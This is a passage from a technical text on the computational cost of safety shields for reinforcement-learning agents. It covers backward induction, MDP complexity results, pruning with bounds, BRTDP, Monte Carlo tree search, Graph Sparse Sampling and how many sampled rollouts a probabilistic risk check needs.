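If any state can follow any other, $b$ can be as large as $|S|$, and each row then takes $|S|^2|A|$ operations, which is the figure *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) gives for the general case. It also gives the storage for a complete $H$-step policy as $|S|H$ entries, since the best action in a state may depend on how many steps are left. A shield that checks the same horizon before every action needs only the values with $H-1$ steps left, so it can overwrite each row once it has computed the next.

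In an environment with 10,000 states, four actions and a horizon of 20, backward induction performs $20 \times 10{,}000 \times 4 = 800{,}000$ updates, one for each state-action pair at each step. With three outcomes per action, it adds up 2.4 million terms, which takes an ordinary computer a fraction of a second. A search through all action sequences would have to check $4^{20}$, or about 1.1 trillion, even if every action had only one outcome. That search would also cover only one starting state, while backward induction covers all 10,000. Doubling the horizon to 40 doubles the work for backward induction but multiplies the number of sequences by another 1.1 trillion.

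Backward induction saves this much because the future depends only on the current state and the number of steps left. The trillion sequences pass through at most 10,000 different states at each step, and backward induction processes each of those states once. This is consistent with the hidden-leaf argument, because every sequence in that tree ends in a different state. $|S|$ is therefore exponential in $H$, and a table of all states would be as large as the search tree. A shield that uses a simulator can also save computation when there are few states and it can recognise identical ones. Kearns and colleagues point out that if only $N_0$ states are reachable from the start, a tree that merges identical states at each level has at most about $N_0 H$ nodes.

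### Each moving object multiplies the number of states

Ten thousand states sounds like a large environment, but two objects are enough to produce it. Suppose a robot moves on a floor of 100 cells. Alone, it has 100 possible positions. If a forklift shares the floor, the state must include both positions, and there are $100 \times 100$ combinations. With $m$ forklifts, there are $100^{m+1}$. Assume for now that the forklifts follow fixed rules, so that each action has one outcome. With four actions and a horizon of 20, the numbers are:

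| Forklifts | States | State-action updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 8,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 800,000 |
| 2 | 1 million | 80 million |
| 3 | 100 million | 8 billion |
| 4 | 10 billion | 800 billion |
| 5 | 1 trillion | 80 trillion |

With five forklifts, computing the table takes more work than trying all 1.1 trillion action sequences from the current state. A single row would also need eight terabytes of memory, at eight bytes per number. If each of the $m$ forklifts moves at random in one of four directions, each action also has $4^m$ possible outcomes, or 1,024 for five forklifts. The ghosts in Pac-Man enlarge a shield's model in the same way.

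Variables other than position also contribute to this growth. Engineers usually describe a system by variables such as whether a door is open or a battery is charged. With $n$ yes-or-no variables there are $2^n$ combinations, so thirty variables give more than a billion states. Liberatore (2004) notes that a model that lists every state is always exponential in the number of variables, which is why planning researchers use shorter descriptions. A short description saves memory, but a shield that applies backward induction to it state by state still has to go through every combination.

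### What complexity theory assumes about the input

A better method than backward induction might still exist, but complexity theory places some limits on how much it could improve. The theory classifies problems by how the time or memory they require grows with the length of the input. The class P contains problems solvable in polynomial time, PSPACE contains those solvable with polynomial memory but possibly exponential time, and EXPTIME (or EXP) contains those solvable in exponential time. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. EXPTIME-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, and researchers believe, but have not proved, that the same is true of PSPACE-complete problems.

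Complexity is measured relative to the length of the input, so the same environment can fall into different complexity classes depending on how it is written down. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) analyses MDPs given as explicit tables, with either visible or partly hidden states. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues, 2018) settles the case where the horizon is written in binary. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) summarises earlier results for models described by variables and adds new ones.

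| Model | Horizon | Complexity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of all states | At most polynomial in the size of the table | P-complete | Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis |
| Table of all states | Written in binary, any size | EXPTIME-complete | Balaji and colleagues |
| Table, but the agent sees the state only partly | At most polynomial in the size of the table | PSPACE-complete | Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis |
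| Description by variables | At most polynomial in the size of the description | PSPACE-complete | Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk |
| Description by variables | Unlimited | EXP-complete | Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk |

These results concern rewards or the probability of reaching a goal. Most of them carry over to safety if we add a step counter to the model and label a state unsafe when the counter has reached $H$ and the agent has not reached the goal. The smallest risk of a violation is then one minus the greatest chance of success. If the model is described by variables, a counter up to 20 takes five yes-or-no variables. If the model is written as a table, the counter multiplies the number of rows by about $H$. This is acceptable when $H$ is 20 but impractical when it is a billion, so the proof for binary horizons does not carry over to safety in this way.

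**Explicit tables.** A shield with an explicit table and a moderate horizon can avoid exponential time, because backward induction runs in polynomial time. The problem is P-complete, which suggests that it has no highly parallel algorithm, since one would lead to a highly parallel algorithm for every problem in P. This hardly matters with a horizon of 20. The example with 10,000 states takes 20 rounds of 40,000 updates, and although the rounds must run in order, the updates within each round are independent and can run in parallel. For deterministic models, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis show that parallel computation can greatly shorten even a long chain of rounds.

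Polynomial-time algorithms can still be slow in practice. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 1995) reports that the polynomial-time methods then available for problems with no final step, which were based on linear programming, were so slow that people rarely used them. The paper also describes a case in which exponential growth comes from the algorithm rather than the problem. Policy iteration starts with any policy and improves it in rounds. A version that changes the action in only one state per round can pass through $2^{N/2-2}$ policies in an MDP with $N$ states before it finds the best one. The usual version improves the actions in all states each round and takes polynomial time for a fixed discount factor. A slow algorithm is therefore weak evidence that a problem is hard, whereas the hidden-leaf argument applies to every algorithm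 that has access only to a simulator.

The second row of the table, where the horizon is written in binary, has little effect on most shields. A horizon of one billion takes 30 binary digits to write, but backward induction needs a billion rounds to reach it. Its running time is therefore exponential in the number of digits. Balaji and colleagues prove that no algorithm can finish in time polynomial in the number of digits in the worst case, which resolved a question open since the 1987 paper. A shield with a horizon of 20 or 1,000 can run all the rounds.

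Shortcuts exist for some MDPs with very long horizons. *Solving H-horizon, stationary Markov decision problems in time proportional to log(H)* (Tseng, 1990) gives an approximate method for discounted problems that takes time growing only with the number of digits in H, and an exact one under an additional stability assumption. Without discounting, Tseng assumes that every fixed policy is "proper", meaning that it eventually ends the process. The factory robot's problem doesn't meet this assumption, because one policy is to stay in the dock forever.

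**Partly hidden states.** A robot that can't see whether the belt is running has to base its decisions on the readings it has received so far, and the number of possible sequences of readings grows exponentially with the horizon. Even when the model fits in a small table, no general method can avoid the exponential cost unless PSPACE-complete problems are much easier than researchers believe. A shield built for the fully visible model doesn't solve this, because it may choose different actions for two situations that the robot can't tell apart.

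Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk use a sand castle to illustrate models that describe states by variables. The two variables are whether a moat exists and whether the castle stands. Digging produces a moat with probability 1/2, and an attempt to build the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't. Small decision trees express these rules, one for each action and variable. Two variables give only four states, so a table would work as well. With 30 variables, the trees may still fit on a few pages, but a full table of transitions would have about $10^{18}$ entries for each action.

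A bounded check on such a model is in PSPACE, provided the horizon isn't enormous. A search can follow one trace to the end, then step back and try the next, storing only the current trace and a few totals. This uses little memory but may take exponential time. Giacobbe and colleagues' shield runs essentially this search in the Atari emulator when the agent's own policy fails. The check is also PSPACE-complete, which suggests that no general method can do it in polynomial time.

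Restricting the agent's plans makes the problem easier in theory. *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* (Goldsmith, Littman and Mundhenk, 1997) shows that the problem is EXP-complete for unrestricted plans but PSPACE-complete for plans of polynomial size with loops. Without loops, it is complete for NP^PP, the class of problems that a computer could solve by guessing a plan and then calculating its probability of success. If the model is deterministic and the plan is a short list of actions, the problem is NP-complete, so a proposed plan is easy to check but may be hard to find. A shield that considers only restricted plans may miss a safe course of action that is too complicated for a short plan, but any plan it finds that meets the safety limit still proves that the limit can be met.

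For unrestricted plans and long horizons, the increase doesn't depend on an unproved assumption. In *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* (2000), Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues state that computing the best policy provably takes more than polynomial time when the model is sufficiently concise. In *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* (2001), Rintanen describes the general pattern as an exponential increase, for example from polynomial to exponential time. The computation is much the same, but its running time is now measured relative to an exponentially shorter input. Replacing a table with a short description therefore makes the environment neither harder nor easier to check.

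### How hard are actual environments?

All of these classes describe the hardest inputs of a given length. A factory with five forklifts may be easy to check if four of them never leave their aisles. The hidden-leaf tree is also a special case, because its states are all safe until the last step and contain no information about what follows. In most environments, there are some signs of danger beforehand, different actions often lead to the same state, and a reasonable policy is safe most of the time. Worst-case results rule out a method that is fast on every input, but they can't be used to predict how long a check will take in a particular game or factory.

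Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, proposed a way to measure the difficulty of an individual MDP. They study how many steps of experience an algorithm needs to have an even chance of finding the policy with the highest reward. For deterministic MDPs with $A$ actions and $T$ steps, they prove that the worst case is about

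$$\frac{T\,A^T}{2},$$

which is again the cost of searching half the leaves of a tree for the one that carries a reward, at $T$ steps per attempt. Yet standard algorithms learn many games with horizons of 100 steps or more, so those games must be far easier than the worst case.

To find out what makes them easier, Laidlaw and colleagues built complete tables for 155 deterministic environments: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from Procgen (a set of computer-generated games) and 33 small gridworlds. They enumerated every state, up to tens of millions per environment, and sometimes shortened the game to keep the table manageable. The horizons range from 10 to 200 steps. The tables let them calculate the best policy exactly and compare it with the policies that learning algorithms found.

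"Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon" reports that an agent can often act optimally without planning its later choices. The agent scores each action by the average reward that would follow if all its later actions were random, then takes the action with the highest score. This rule is optimal in 104 of the paper's 155 environments. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of those 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51.

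The effective horizon extends this observation to environments where the agent must look a little further ahead. With $A$ actions available, a planner that tries every action sequence of length $k$ and continues each one with $m$ random rollouts needs $A^k m$ rollouts per decision. The random rollouts therefore add as much computation as another $\log_A m$ levels of exhaustive search. The effective horizon is the sum $k + \log_A m$, roughly the depth of search needed to identify the best next action. With 18 actions, for example, two levels of search and 324 rollouts per sequence take as much computation as four levels. Laidlaw and colleagues prove bounds that are exponential only in the effective horizon, which is much shorter than the full horizon in most of the 155 environments. The bounds matched the performance of PPO and DQN better than earlier bounds did on all four measures. They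 also predicted how learning would change when the researchers altered the reward or started from a pre-trained policy.

These findings concern reward, not safety, and cover only deterministic environments. They show that a long horizon doesn't always require a large search, but a short effective horizon for reward doesn't imply a short one for safety. Random actions can be a poor guide to what a careful agent could achieve. With a horizon of six, taking *along* at the edge of the conveyor belt leads to the acid with probability 0.1. After *back*, a robot that acts at random goes *forward* half the time, and then ends up on the belt with probability 11/30, just early enough to reach the acid on the sixth step. Random rollouts therefore give *back* an estimated risk of about 0.18, which makes *along* look safer, although a robot that goes *back* and stays in the dock runs no risk.

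With two levels of exhaustive search, the planner would rank the actions correctly, because it would also try *back* followed by *stay*, which leaves too little time for an accident. But the required depth grows with the horizon, because more random steps give the robot more time to wander onto the belt. At a horizon of 20, the planner has to search 16 levels before the random rollouts begin. If the rollouts kept the robot in the dock, the planner would rank the two actions correctly after searching a single level.

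A designer can't easily tell in advance whether an environment is easy. Laidlaw and colleagues needed a complete table of each environment to calculate their measure and the bounds they compared it with. With such a table, a shield can compute the smallest achievable risk by backward induction instead of estimating it.

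## How much work is saved by merging and pruning futures?

A shield that searches forward from the current state can merge repeated states as it finds them, which gives it part of the computational savings of backward induction without a table of the whole environment. It can also abandon a branch once nothing further along it could change the decision.

### From a tree to a layered graph

To merge repeated states, the search keeps a record of every pair of a state and a number of steps left:

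1. It enters the current state with $H$ steps left.
2. For each action, it gets the possible next states from the model, each with one step fewer left.
3. If a pair is already in the record, the search links to the existing entry. Otherwise it adds a new one.
4. After the last step, it works backwards and computes one violation probability per entry.

The tree becomes a graph with one layer per step. On the factory floor, a robot starting at the edge can be in three states after one step (dock, belt 1 or goal) and in four after two steps. No layer can have more than seven entries, because the floor has only seven states. If the robot has three actions on each belt cell and a trace ends at the goal or the acid, the totals are:

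| Horizon | Traces in the tree | Entries in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | 13 |
| 6 | 165 | 33 |
| 10 | 1,110 | 61 |
| 20 | 136,465 | 131 |

From the fifth step on, each extra step adds seven entries to the graph, while it multiplies the number of traces by about 1.6.

The merge is exact if the two situations agree on everything that affects the rest of the check, including the number of steps left. At belt 1 the risk is 1 with three steps left and 0 with two, so a search that ignored the steps left could reuse the 0 and let the robot onto the belt. Extra steps never lower the risk, so a search can safely use the stored risk for ten steps as an upper limit on the risk for eight.

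If a safety rule depends on earlier events, the state must also record the relevant history. In the water tank, the valve must hold each setting for three seconds, so two situations with the same water level differ if the valve opened one second ago in one and three seconds ago in the other. The valve is open or closed and has held that setting for one, two, or at least three seconds. These six combinations turn 100 water levels into 600 states. A step counter also enlarges the model, but Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014) point out in *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms* that a search may visit only a small part of it.

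If the check estimates the risk under the agent's current policy, the state should also include the policy's memory. Including irrelevant details, however, can prevent merging. A saved game that contains a running clock never matches an earlier one, so the search merges nothing, even if the clock has no effect on play.

### Blocking and allowing before the search is complete

A search can often decide about an action while most of its futures are still unexplored. It keeps a lower bound $L$ and an upper bound $U$ on the violation probability of every state, starting with $L = 0$ and $U = 1$ for states it knows nothing about. The bounds for an action are weighted averages over its outcomes:

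$$L(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,L(s'), \qquad U(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,U(s').$$

If all later choices are the safest available, a state's $L$ and $U$ are the smallest $L$ and the smallest $U$ among its actions. With a 10 percent limit, the shield can block an action once $L(s,a) > 0.1$ and allow it once $U(s,a) \le 0.1$.

Suppose a robot reaches a crossing as a forklift approaches, and it can *cross* or *wait*. If it crosses, the forklift brakes with probability 0.6, keeps coming with probability 0.25 and turns with probability 0.15. The search examines "keeps coming" first. In that state, the robot can stop, with a 0.6 probability of collision, or swerve, with a 0.5 probability. The lowest possible risk there is therefore 0.5, which adds $0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.125$ to the risk of crossing. This exceeds the limit even if the other two outcomes are harmless, so the shield blocks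 crossing without exploring those outcomes, which make up 75 percent of the probability.

If the robot waits, the forklift passes with probability 0.92, stops with probability 0.05 and reverses with probability 0.03. After it passes, the search finds that standing still is safe for the rest of the horizon. Even if both other outcomes end in disaster, the risk is 0.08, so the shield allows the action.

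| | Bounds for *cross* | Bounds for *wait* |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| After examining "keeps coming" | 0.125 to 0.875 | 0 to 1 |
| After examining "passes" | 0.125 to 0.875 | 0 to 0.08 |

To block *cross*, the search had to examine every action the robot could take in one state, but it could skip most of the outcomes. Allowing *wait* required only one good action after the forklift passed, but the search had to cover outcomes with a total probability of at least 90 percent. A stricter limit makes it easier to block an action and harder to allow one. At a limit of zero, the shield can't allow *wait* until it has found a safe continuation for each of the three outcomes.

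### What pruning saves in games

Game programs have used such bounds for decades. Lanctot and colleagues describe Star1, an algorithm for games with dice, with an example in which values run from −10 to 10. A roll has three equally likely outcomes, and only an average between 4 and 5 would affect the choice higher up in the tree. The first outcome is worth 2, so the average lies between $(2-10-10)/3 = -6$ and $(2+10+10)/3 \approx 7.3$, and the search must continue. If the second outcome is worth 0 or less, the average can't exceed 4, so Star1 skips the third. In a safety check, values run from 0 to 1, and the risk limit replaces the window from 4 to 5.

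The Star2 refinement first tries a single move after each outcome, which may give a good enough bound. The Atari shield uses the same idea in a game without dice by trying the agent's own policy first.

Pruning also works on a tree of samples. Forward Search Sparse Sampling (FSSS), which Walsh and colleagues introduced in 2010, builds the sparse-sampling tree one path at a time. Barenboim and Indelman (2022), in *Adaptive Information Belief Space Planning*, describe how it works. Each iteration starts at the root and descends to the full depth. When it reaches a new state, it draws $M$ sampled outcomes for every action, and it maintains upper and lower bounds that let it drop inferior actions. It can stop at any time with a usable answer. Without pruning, it completes the same tree as sparse sampling after

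$$(|A|\,M)^d$$

iterations at depth $d$. For 18 actions, two samples each and a depth of five, that is about 60 million.

FSSS can prune only if it starts with limits on the possible values. Barenboim and Indelman had no such limits for their rewards, which measured uncertainty, but a violation probability always lies between 0 and 1. The bounds apply to the sampled tree, not the environment, so they can't reveal an accident that the samples missed.

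The best case for pruning is easiest to calculate for chess-like games, where two players alternate and nothing is random. With $b$ moves per turn and $H$ turns, a full search evaluates $b^H$ final positions. Alpha-beta pruning skips positions that can't affect the result, and it skips most when it tries the best move first everywhere. To prove that a player can achieve some result, it then needs one move at each of that player's turns and every reply by the opponent, or about $b^{H/2}$ positions. To prove that the player can't do better, it needs one reply by the opponent and every move by the player. Together this makes

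$$b^{\lceil H/2 \rceil} + b^{\lfloor H/2 \rfloor} - 1.$$

With four moves per turn and 20 turns, the search evaluates about 2.1 million positions in the best case, instead of 1.1 trillion. With 40 turns, the best case is 2.2 trillion. Pruning therefore roughly doubles the number of turns that can be searched with the same work, but the work still grows exponentially, by a factor of $\sqrt{b}$ per turn instead of $b$. In a safety game, the environment and the agent each take a turn in every time step, so 40 turns cover only 20 time steps.

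If the search tries the worst moves first, pruning saves no work. Cutoffs are also rarer when moves have random outcomes, because a single outcome is seldom probable enough to decide whether a branch can be cut. In the tree with one hidden safe leaf, the bounds stay at 0 and 1 until the search has found that leaf or visited all the others.

### Exploring only part of a large model

Brázdil and colleagues applied bounds to models with millions of states. Their question was how likely a system is to reach a given state if all choices make this as likely as possible, which for an unsafe state is the worst-case risk. Their main algorithm, bounded real-time dynamic programming (BRTDP), has the full transition probabilities but doesn't build the whole model. It repeats two phases:

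1. It simulates one path from the starting state, always taking an action with the highest upper bound.
2. It goes back along the path and updates the bounds of every state on it.

It stops when the two bounds for the starting state are close enough. To compute the smallest risk instead, the simulation would follow the lowest lower bound.

Without a horizon, the upper bound may never fall to the true risk. Suppose the factory robot can no longer step *on* the belt deliberately. The largest possible risk at the dock is 0.1, from going *along* once. But the robot can also stay in the dock or return to it, and because the dock's upper bound starts at 1, these actions keep it at 1 forever. BRTDP solves this by detecting such loops during the simulation and merging their states into one. A check with a step counter avoids the problem because the counter rises with each step, so no state can recur.

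Brázdil and colleagues compared BRTDP with PRISM, a widely used verification program, which ran value iteration (backward induction repeated until the values settle). They tested both on three models of network protocols and a fourth model called *mer*, with between 345,000 and 26.6 million states. BRTDP was between 15 and 190 times as fast. It took 0.43 seconds on a wireless protocol with 5 million states, compared with 83 seconds for PRISM, and 2.4 seconds on *mer* with 17.7 million states, compared with 158. On average, BRTDP visited about a thousandth of the states. Both programs were set to a precision of at least one in a million, which is much finer than a shield needs to compare a risk with a 10 percent limit.

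Rare events can undo part of this gain. When the simulation picked outcomes according to their actual probabilities, lowering one probability in *mer* from 0.9999 to 0.0001 raised the time from 11 to 67 seconds, because the simulation stopped visiting important states. Favouring outcomes with a wide gap between their bounds kept the time below 3 seconds. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the work, extends the method and corrects errors in the original theory.

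### Monte Carlo tree search and the narrow route to harm

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is the planning method behind the best-known Go programs. It grows a tree towards the futures that look most promising. In each iteration it follows the tree down to a leaf, adds one or more successors, runs a rollout from there, and passes the result back up. Ashok, Brázdil and colleagues (2018), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes*, describe the usual rule for choosing the way down, which picks the child with the highest value of

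$$\frac{v}{n} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln n_{\text{parent}}}{n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of visits to the child, and $v$ is the number of those visits whose rollout reached the target. The first term favours children that have led to the target, the second favours rarely visited children, and the constant $C$ sets the balance between the two terms.

Now suppose the search is looking for an accident that happens only if the robot takes one particular action out of four at each of ten steps. Until a rollout reaches the accident, $v$ is zero everywhere, so the formula spreads the search's visits evenly. Each iteration then has a chance of about $1/4^{10}$, or one in a million, of finding the route. After 1,000 iterations, the search has most likely found nothing, and its estimated risk is zero for every action. Rare outcomes cause the same problem even when the robot has no choice to make. If an event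 has a probability of 1 in 1,000, a search that takes 500 samples misses it 61 percent of the time.

More iterations eventually correct such errors. In the long run, for a finite horizon and a suitable $C$, the expected error after $n$ iterations is of order $\log(n)/n$. However, Barenboim and Indelman cite a worst case in which the number of iterations needed is a tower of exponentials, $\exp(\exp(\cdots\exp(1)))$, with one exponential fewer than the depth of the tree. This is about 3.8 million iterations at depth four and a number with more than a million digits at depth five.

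The more serious problem for a shield is that plain MCTS gives no bound on its error, so its result doesn't show whether there is no dangerous route or the search missed one. Ashok and colleagues therefore combined MCTS with the bounds from BRTDP. The upper bound on the risk stays high as long as the unexplored part could contain a dangerous route, so a shield that requires a low upper bound won't approve an action just because the search stopped before finding one.

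The tree also helps in a case where BRTDP fails. A protocol sends messages that rarely fail. Three failures in a row bring the system down, and any success returns it to the start. If one message in 1,000 fails, a simulation takes about a billion steps on average to reach the breakdown. MCTS reaches it in three iterations because it adds the intermediate states to its tree one after another and starts new simulations from them.

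Ashok and colleagues tested twelve models with a limit of ten minutes. They built six of them by attaching this difficult protocol to standard models, either as a separate branch or as a component running alongside ("combined" in the table). The table gives times in seconds for a selection:

| Model | States | States explored by MCTS with BRTDP | Value iteration | BRTDP | MCTS with BRTDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
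| Consensus | 22,656 | 7,263 | 1.13 | 6.15 | 6.48 |
| Leader | 237,656 | 137,663 | 8.94 | 15.06 | 15.79 |
| Firewire | 212,268 | 679 | 6.99 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| *mer* | 17,722,564 | 4,710 | no result | 3.63 | 4.79 |
| Firewire, combined | 849,072 | 1,658 | 20.77 | no result | 9.55 |
| Wireless, combined | 23,832,932 | 1,794 | no result | no result | 2.25 |

Leader and Firewire have about the same number of states, but the search had to visit more than half of them in one model and 0.3 percent in the other. The number of states is therefore a poor predictor of how much work pruning will save. When the search has to visit a large share of the states, plain value iteration is faster because it doesn't spend time on simulations.

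Value iteration's failure on *mer* in 2018 was probably due to the default memory settings, since PRISM had solved the model at the same size in 2014. The extra exploration did little harm on the easy models. Ashok and colleagues set $C$ to 25, far above the usual values, and the search became slower when they lowered it.

### Sharing states that never repeat

Exact merging fails when positions and speeds are continuous, because two simulated futures almost never arrive at exactly the same numbers. Graph Sparse Sampling (GSS), the 2026 method by Lev-Yehudi and Indelman, gets around this by choosing the states of each layer first and working out afterwards how likely each action is to lead to them:

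1. From the current state, it draws a set of candidate actions.
2. It picks a probability distribution $q$ over next states, called the proposal, and draws $C$ states from it. All actions share this layer.
3. It draws candidate actions for each of the $C$ states, then another shared layer, and continues to depth $T$.
4. It estimates the value of the last layer with rollouts of a simple policy.
5. Working backwards, it scores each action by a weighted average over the whole next layer, and gives each state the score of its best action.

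Each layer has $C$ states however deep it is, so the graph doesn't branch. The weights correct for the fact that the states came from $q$ and not from the action. For action $a$ in state $s$, the weight of a shared state $s'$ is

$$\rho(s') = \frac{P(s' \mid s,a)}{q(s')},$$

where $P$ and $q$ are densities if the states are continuous. GSS divides the weighted sum by the sum of the weights.

The slippery floor shows how one set of samples can serve two actions. Let $q$ pick belt 1 or the goal with equal probability, and suppose four draws give two of each. With enough steps left, belt 1 has a risk of 1 and the goal a risk of 0. For *along*, which slips with probability 0.1, the weights are $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$ and $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$, and the estimated risk is

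$$\frac{2 \times 0.2 \times 1 + 2 \times 1.8 \times 0}{2 \times 0.2 + 2 \times 1.8} = 0.1.$$

For *on*, the weights are 2 and 0, and the same four states give a risk of 1. *Back* leads to the dock, which isn't in the layer, so all its weights are zero and the samples contain no information about it.

This is why the guarantee requires overlap, meaning that the ratio $P/q$ must stay below some number $d$ for every state and action. On the floor, a proposal that picks the dock, belt 1 and the goal equally often has $d = 3$ for the robot's choices at the edge. If every action sequence leads somewhere different, the number of places a shared layer has to cover grows exponentially with the depth, and so does $d$. The method therefore doesn't contradict the lower bound for sparse sampling.

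With a finite set of actions, known transition densities, exact values for the last layer and rewards of at most $R$, Lev-Yehudi and Indelman prove that the chosen action is within $\varepsilon$ of the best one, with high probability, if each layer has about $R^2 d^2 T^4/\varepsilon^2$ states. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the totals are

$$\frac{R^2 d^2\, T^5}{\varepsilon^2} \text{ sampled states} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{|A|\,R^4 d^4\, T^9}{\varepsilon^4} \text{ backup operations}.$$

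GSS uses more operations than samples because it compares every state and action in one layer with every state in the next. If $d$ stays the same, doubling the horizon multiplies the samples by 32 and the operations by 512. Although this growth is polynomial, the work can still be large. For four actions, 20 steps, $d = 3$, 95 percent confidence and an allowed error of a tenth of the largest possible return, the explicit formula in the proof sets the number of states per layer at about 290 million.

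Part of the growth occurs because returns add up over $T$ steps. A violation probability never exceeds 1, so the same proof would give $T^3$ samples and $T^5$ operations for it, though Lev-Yehudi and Indelman don't treat this case. They tested GSS on return, not as a safety shield, in three simulated control problems with at most 2,048 states per layer.

**Rotating double integrator.** The planner steers a point in four dimensions to a target while a rotating frame pushes it off course. Lev-Yehudi and Indelman increased the rotation to make the simple controller guiding the search less suitable. They compared GSS with two versions of MCTS for continuous problems, DPW and VPW. At a moderate rotation of 0.9, GSS scored 46.8, while the tree planners scored 45.9 and 46.0 with 0.01 seconds per decision and 46.5 and 46.8 with one second. At the strongest rotation, GSS scored 37.3 in under 0.7 seconds,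 while the tree planners scored 26.1 and 29.7 with 0.01 seconds and 39.2 and 38.3 with one second. GSS therefore had a clear lead only when the tree planners had little time.

In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft must land without drifting too far or tipping over, with a 1,000-point penalty for either failure. GSS averaged 78.6 points with 0.05 seconds per decision. The tree planners' best average was 74.4, and they did worse with more time. But with its smallest budget, GSS averaged 30.8, with a standard error of 20. The paper reports only returns, but about five failures in 100 landings would produce these figures. A shield would have to be judged by the number of failures, which an average return can hide.

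In the Reacher test, a robot arm with two joints moves its fingertip to a target. GSS scored between −8.0 and −6.1, better at every budget than a standard controller's −9.4, but each decision took 0.4 to 5.7 seconds, far longer than the movement it controlled. The test did not compare GSS with a tree planner.

GSS ran on a graphics processor and the tree planners on an ordinary one, so the times compare hardware as well as methods.

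Two features of these tests could make GSS less reliable in a shield. In the first two problems, GSS built its proposal from the 95 or 80 percent of state-action pairs with the best scores. This suits a search for high returns, but it can leave fewer samples of the states where accidents happen. In Lunar Lander and Reacher, some or all of the motion is deterministic, so the transition has no ordinary density and GSS blurs it slightly to compute the weights. The proof limits the resulting error only if values change gradually between nearby states, but the risk of a collision can jump from 0 to 1 at the surface of a wall.

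## How many sampled rollouts does a probabilistic check need?

Merging, pruning and shared samples help a shield search through the agent's later choices. A shield that only estimates the risk under the agent's current policy doesn't need this search, because the policy already determines how those choices are made. It can simulate the policy many times from the current state and count how many rollouts end in a violation.

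### From Hoeffding's inequality to a number of rollouts

Suppose the shield runs $m$ independent rollouts of $H$ steps, which all start with action $a$ in state $s$ and then follow the policy $\pi$. Let $X_i$ be 1 if rollout $i$ enters an unsafe state and 0 if it doesn't. Each $X_i$ is 1 with probability $p = p^{\pi}_H(s,a)$, so the share of failed rollouts, $\hat p$, is an estimate of $p$. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often this estimate is off by $\varepsilon$ or more:

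$$\Pr\left(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}.$$

For a confidence of $1-\delta$, the right-hand side must be at most $\delta$. Taking logarithms gives $2m\varepsilon^2 \ge \ln(2/\delta)$, and therefore

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) proves a bound on the number of rollouts a shield needs when it samples from the true dynamics. A learned model adds errors of its own. With an allowed error of 0.05 and 95 percent confidence, the shield needs 738 rollouts. Raising the confidence to 99.9 percent only about doubles that number, to 1,521, while halving the allowed error instead quadruples it.

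The formula for the number of rollouts, $m$, includes neither the horizon $H$ nor the number of states, because the shield reduces each rollout to a yes or no, and the variance of a yes-or-no result is at most 1/4. Each rollout takes up to $H$ model steps, so the total is at most $mH$. On the floor with five forklifts, backward induction over 20 steps took 80 trillion updates, while sampling 738 rollouts takes at most 14,760 model steps. Doubling the horizon only doubles that maximum.

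The shield must also allow for the error in its estimate. Goodall and Belardinelli accept an action only when its estimated risk is at most $\Delta - \varepsilon$, where $\Delta$ is the risk limit and $\varepsilon$ is the error. With a 10 percent limit and an error of 0.05, an action passes if at most 36 of the 738 rollouts fail. This test nearly always blocks an action with a true risk of 7 percent, even though that risk is within the limit. A smaller $\varepsilon$ would let the action through but would require more rollouts.

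Hoeffding's inequality is simple but requires more rollouts than necessary. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) recommends the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution of the number of failures. For an error of 0.01 at 95 percent confidence, this interval needs at most 9,701 rollouts, while Hoeffding's inequality needs 18,445.

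Budde and colleagues also surveyed the default methods in existing statistical verification tools. Of the ten tools that let the user set the precision, only two used a method that reliably delivers the stated confidence. A common mistake is to recompute the interval after every rollout and stop as soon as it is narrow enough. The interval's width depends on the same rollouts as the estimate, so lucky results can end sampling too early. A shield can avoid this by fixing $m$ in advance.

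### The estimate covers only one policy

More rollouts make the estimate more precise, but they don't show whether a safer continuation exists. With a horizon of six, *back* looks as risky as *along* no matter how many rollouts the shield runs, even though the robot could stay safely in the dock.

The shield could sample other continuations as well, but then all its estimates must be accurate at the same time. The union bound states that the probability of at least one of several events is no larger than the sum of their probabilities. With $K$ candidates, the shield can therefore allow each estimate an error probability of $\delta/K$, which requires

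$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

rollouts per candidate. Without this correction, the shield would tend to pick a candidate whose rollouts happened to go well.

With an error of 0.05, checking ten candidate policies takes 1,199 rollouts per policy, which is quite feasible. Checking all $4^{20}$ possible 20-step sequences, with four possible actions at each step, takes 6,283 rollouts per sequence. That is only about five times as many per candidate, but there are 1.1 trillion candidates, so the total is about 7 quadrillion rollouts. Even if every sequence fails the test, a contingent plan might still pass.

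### When no rollout fails

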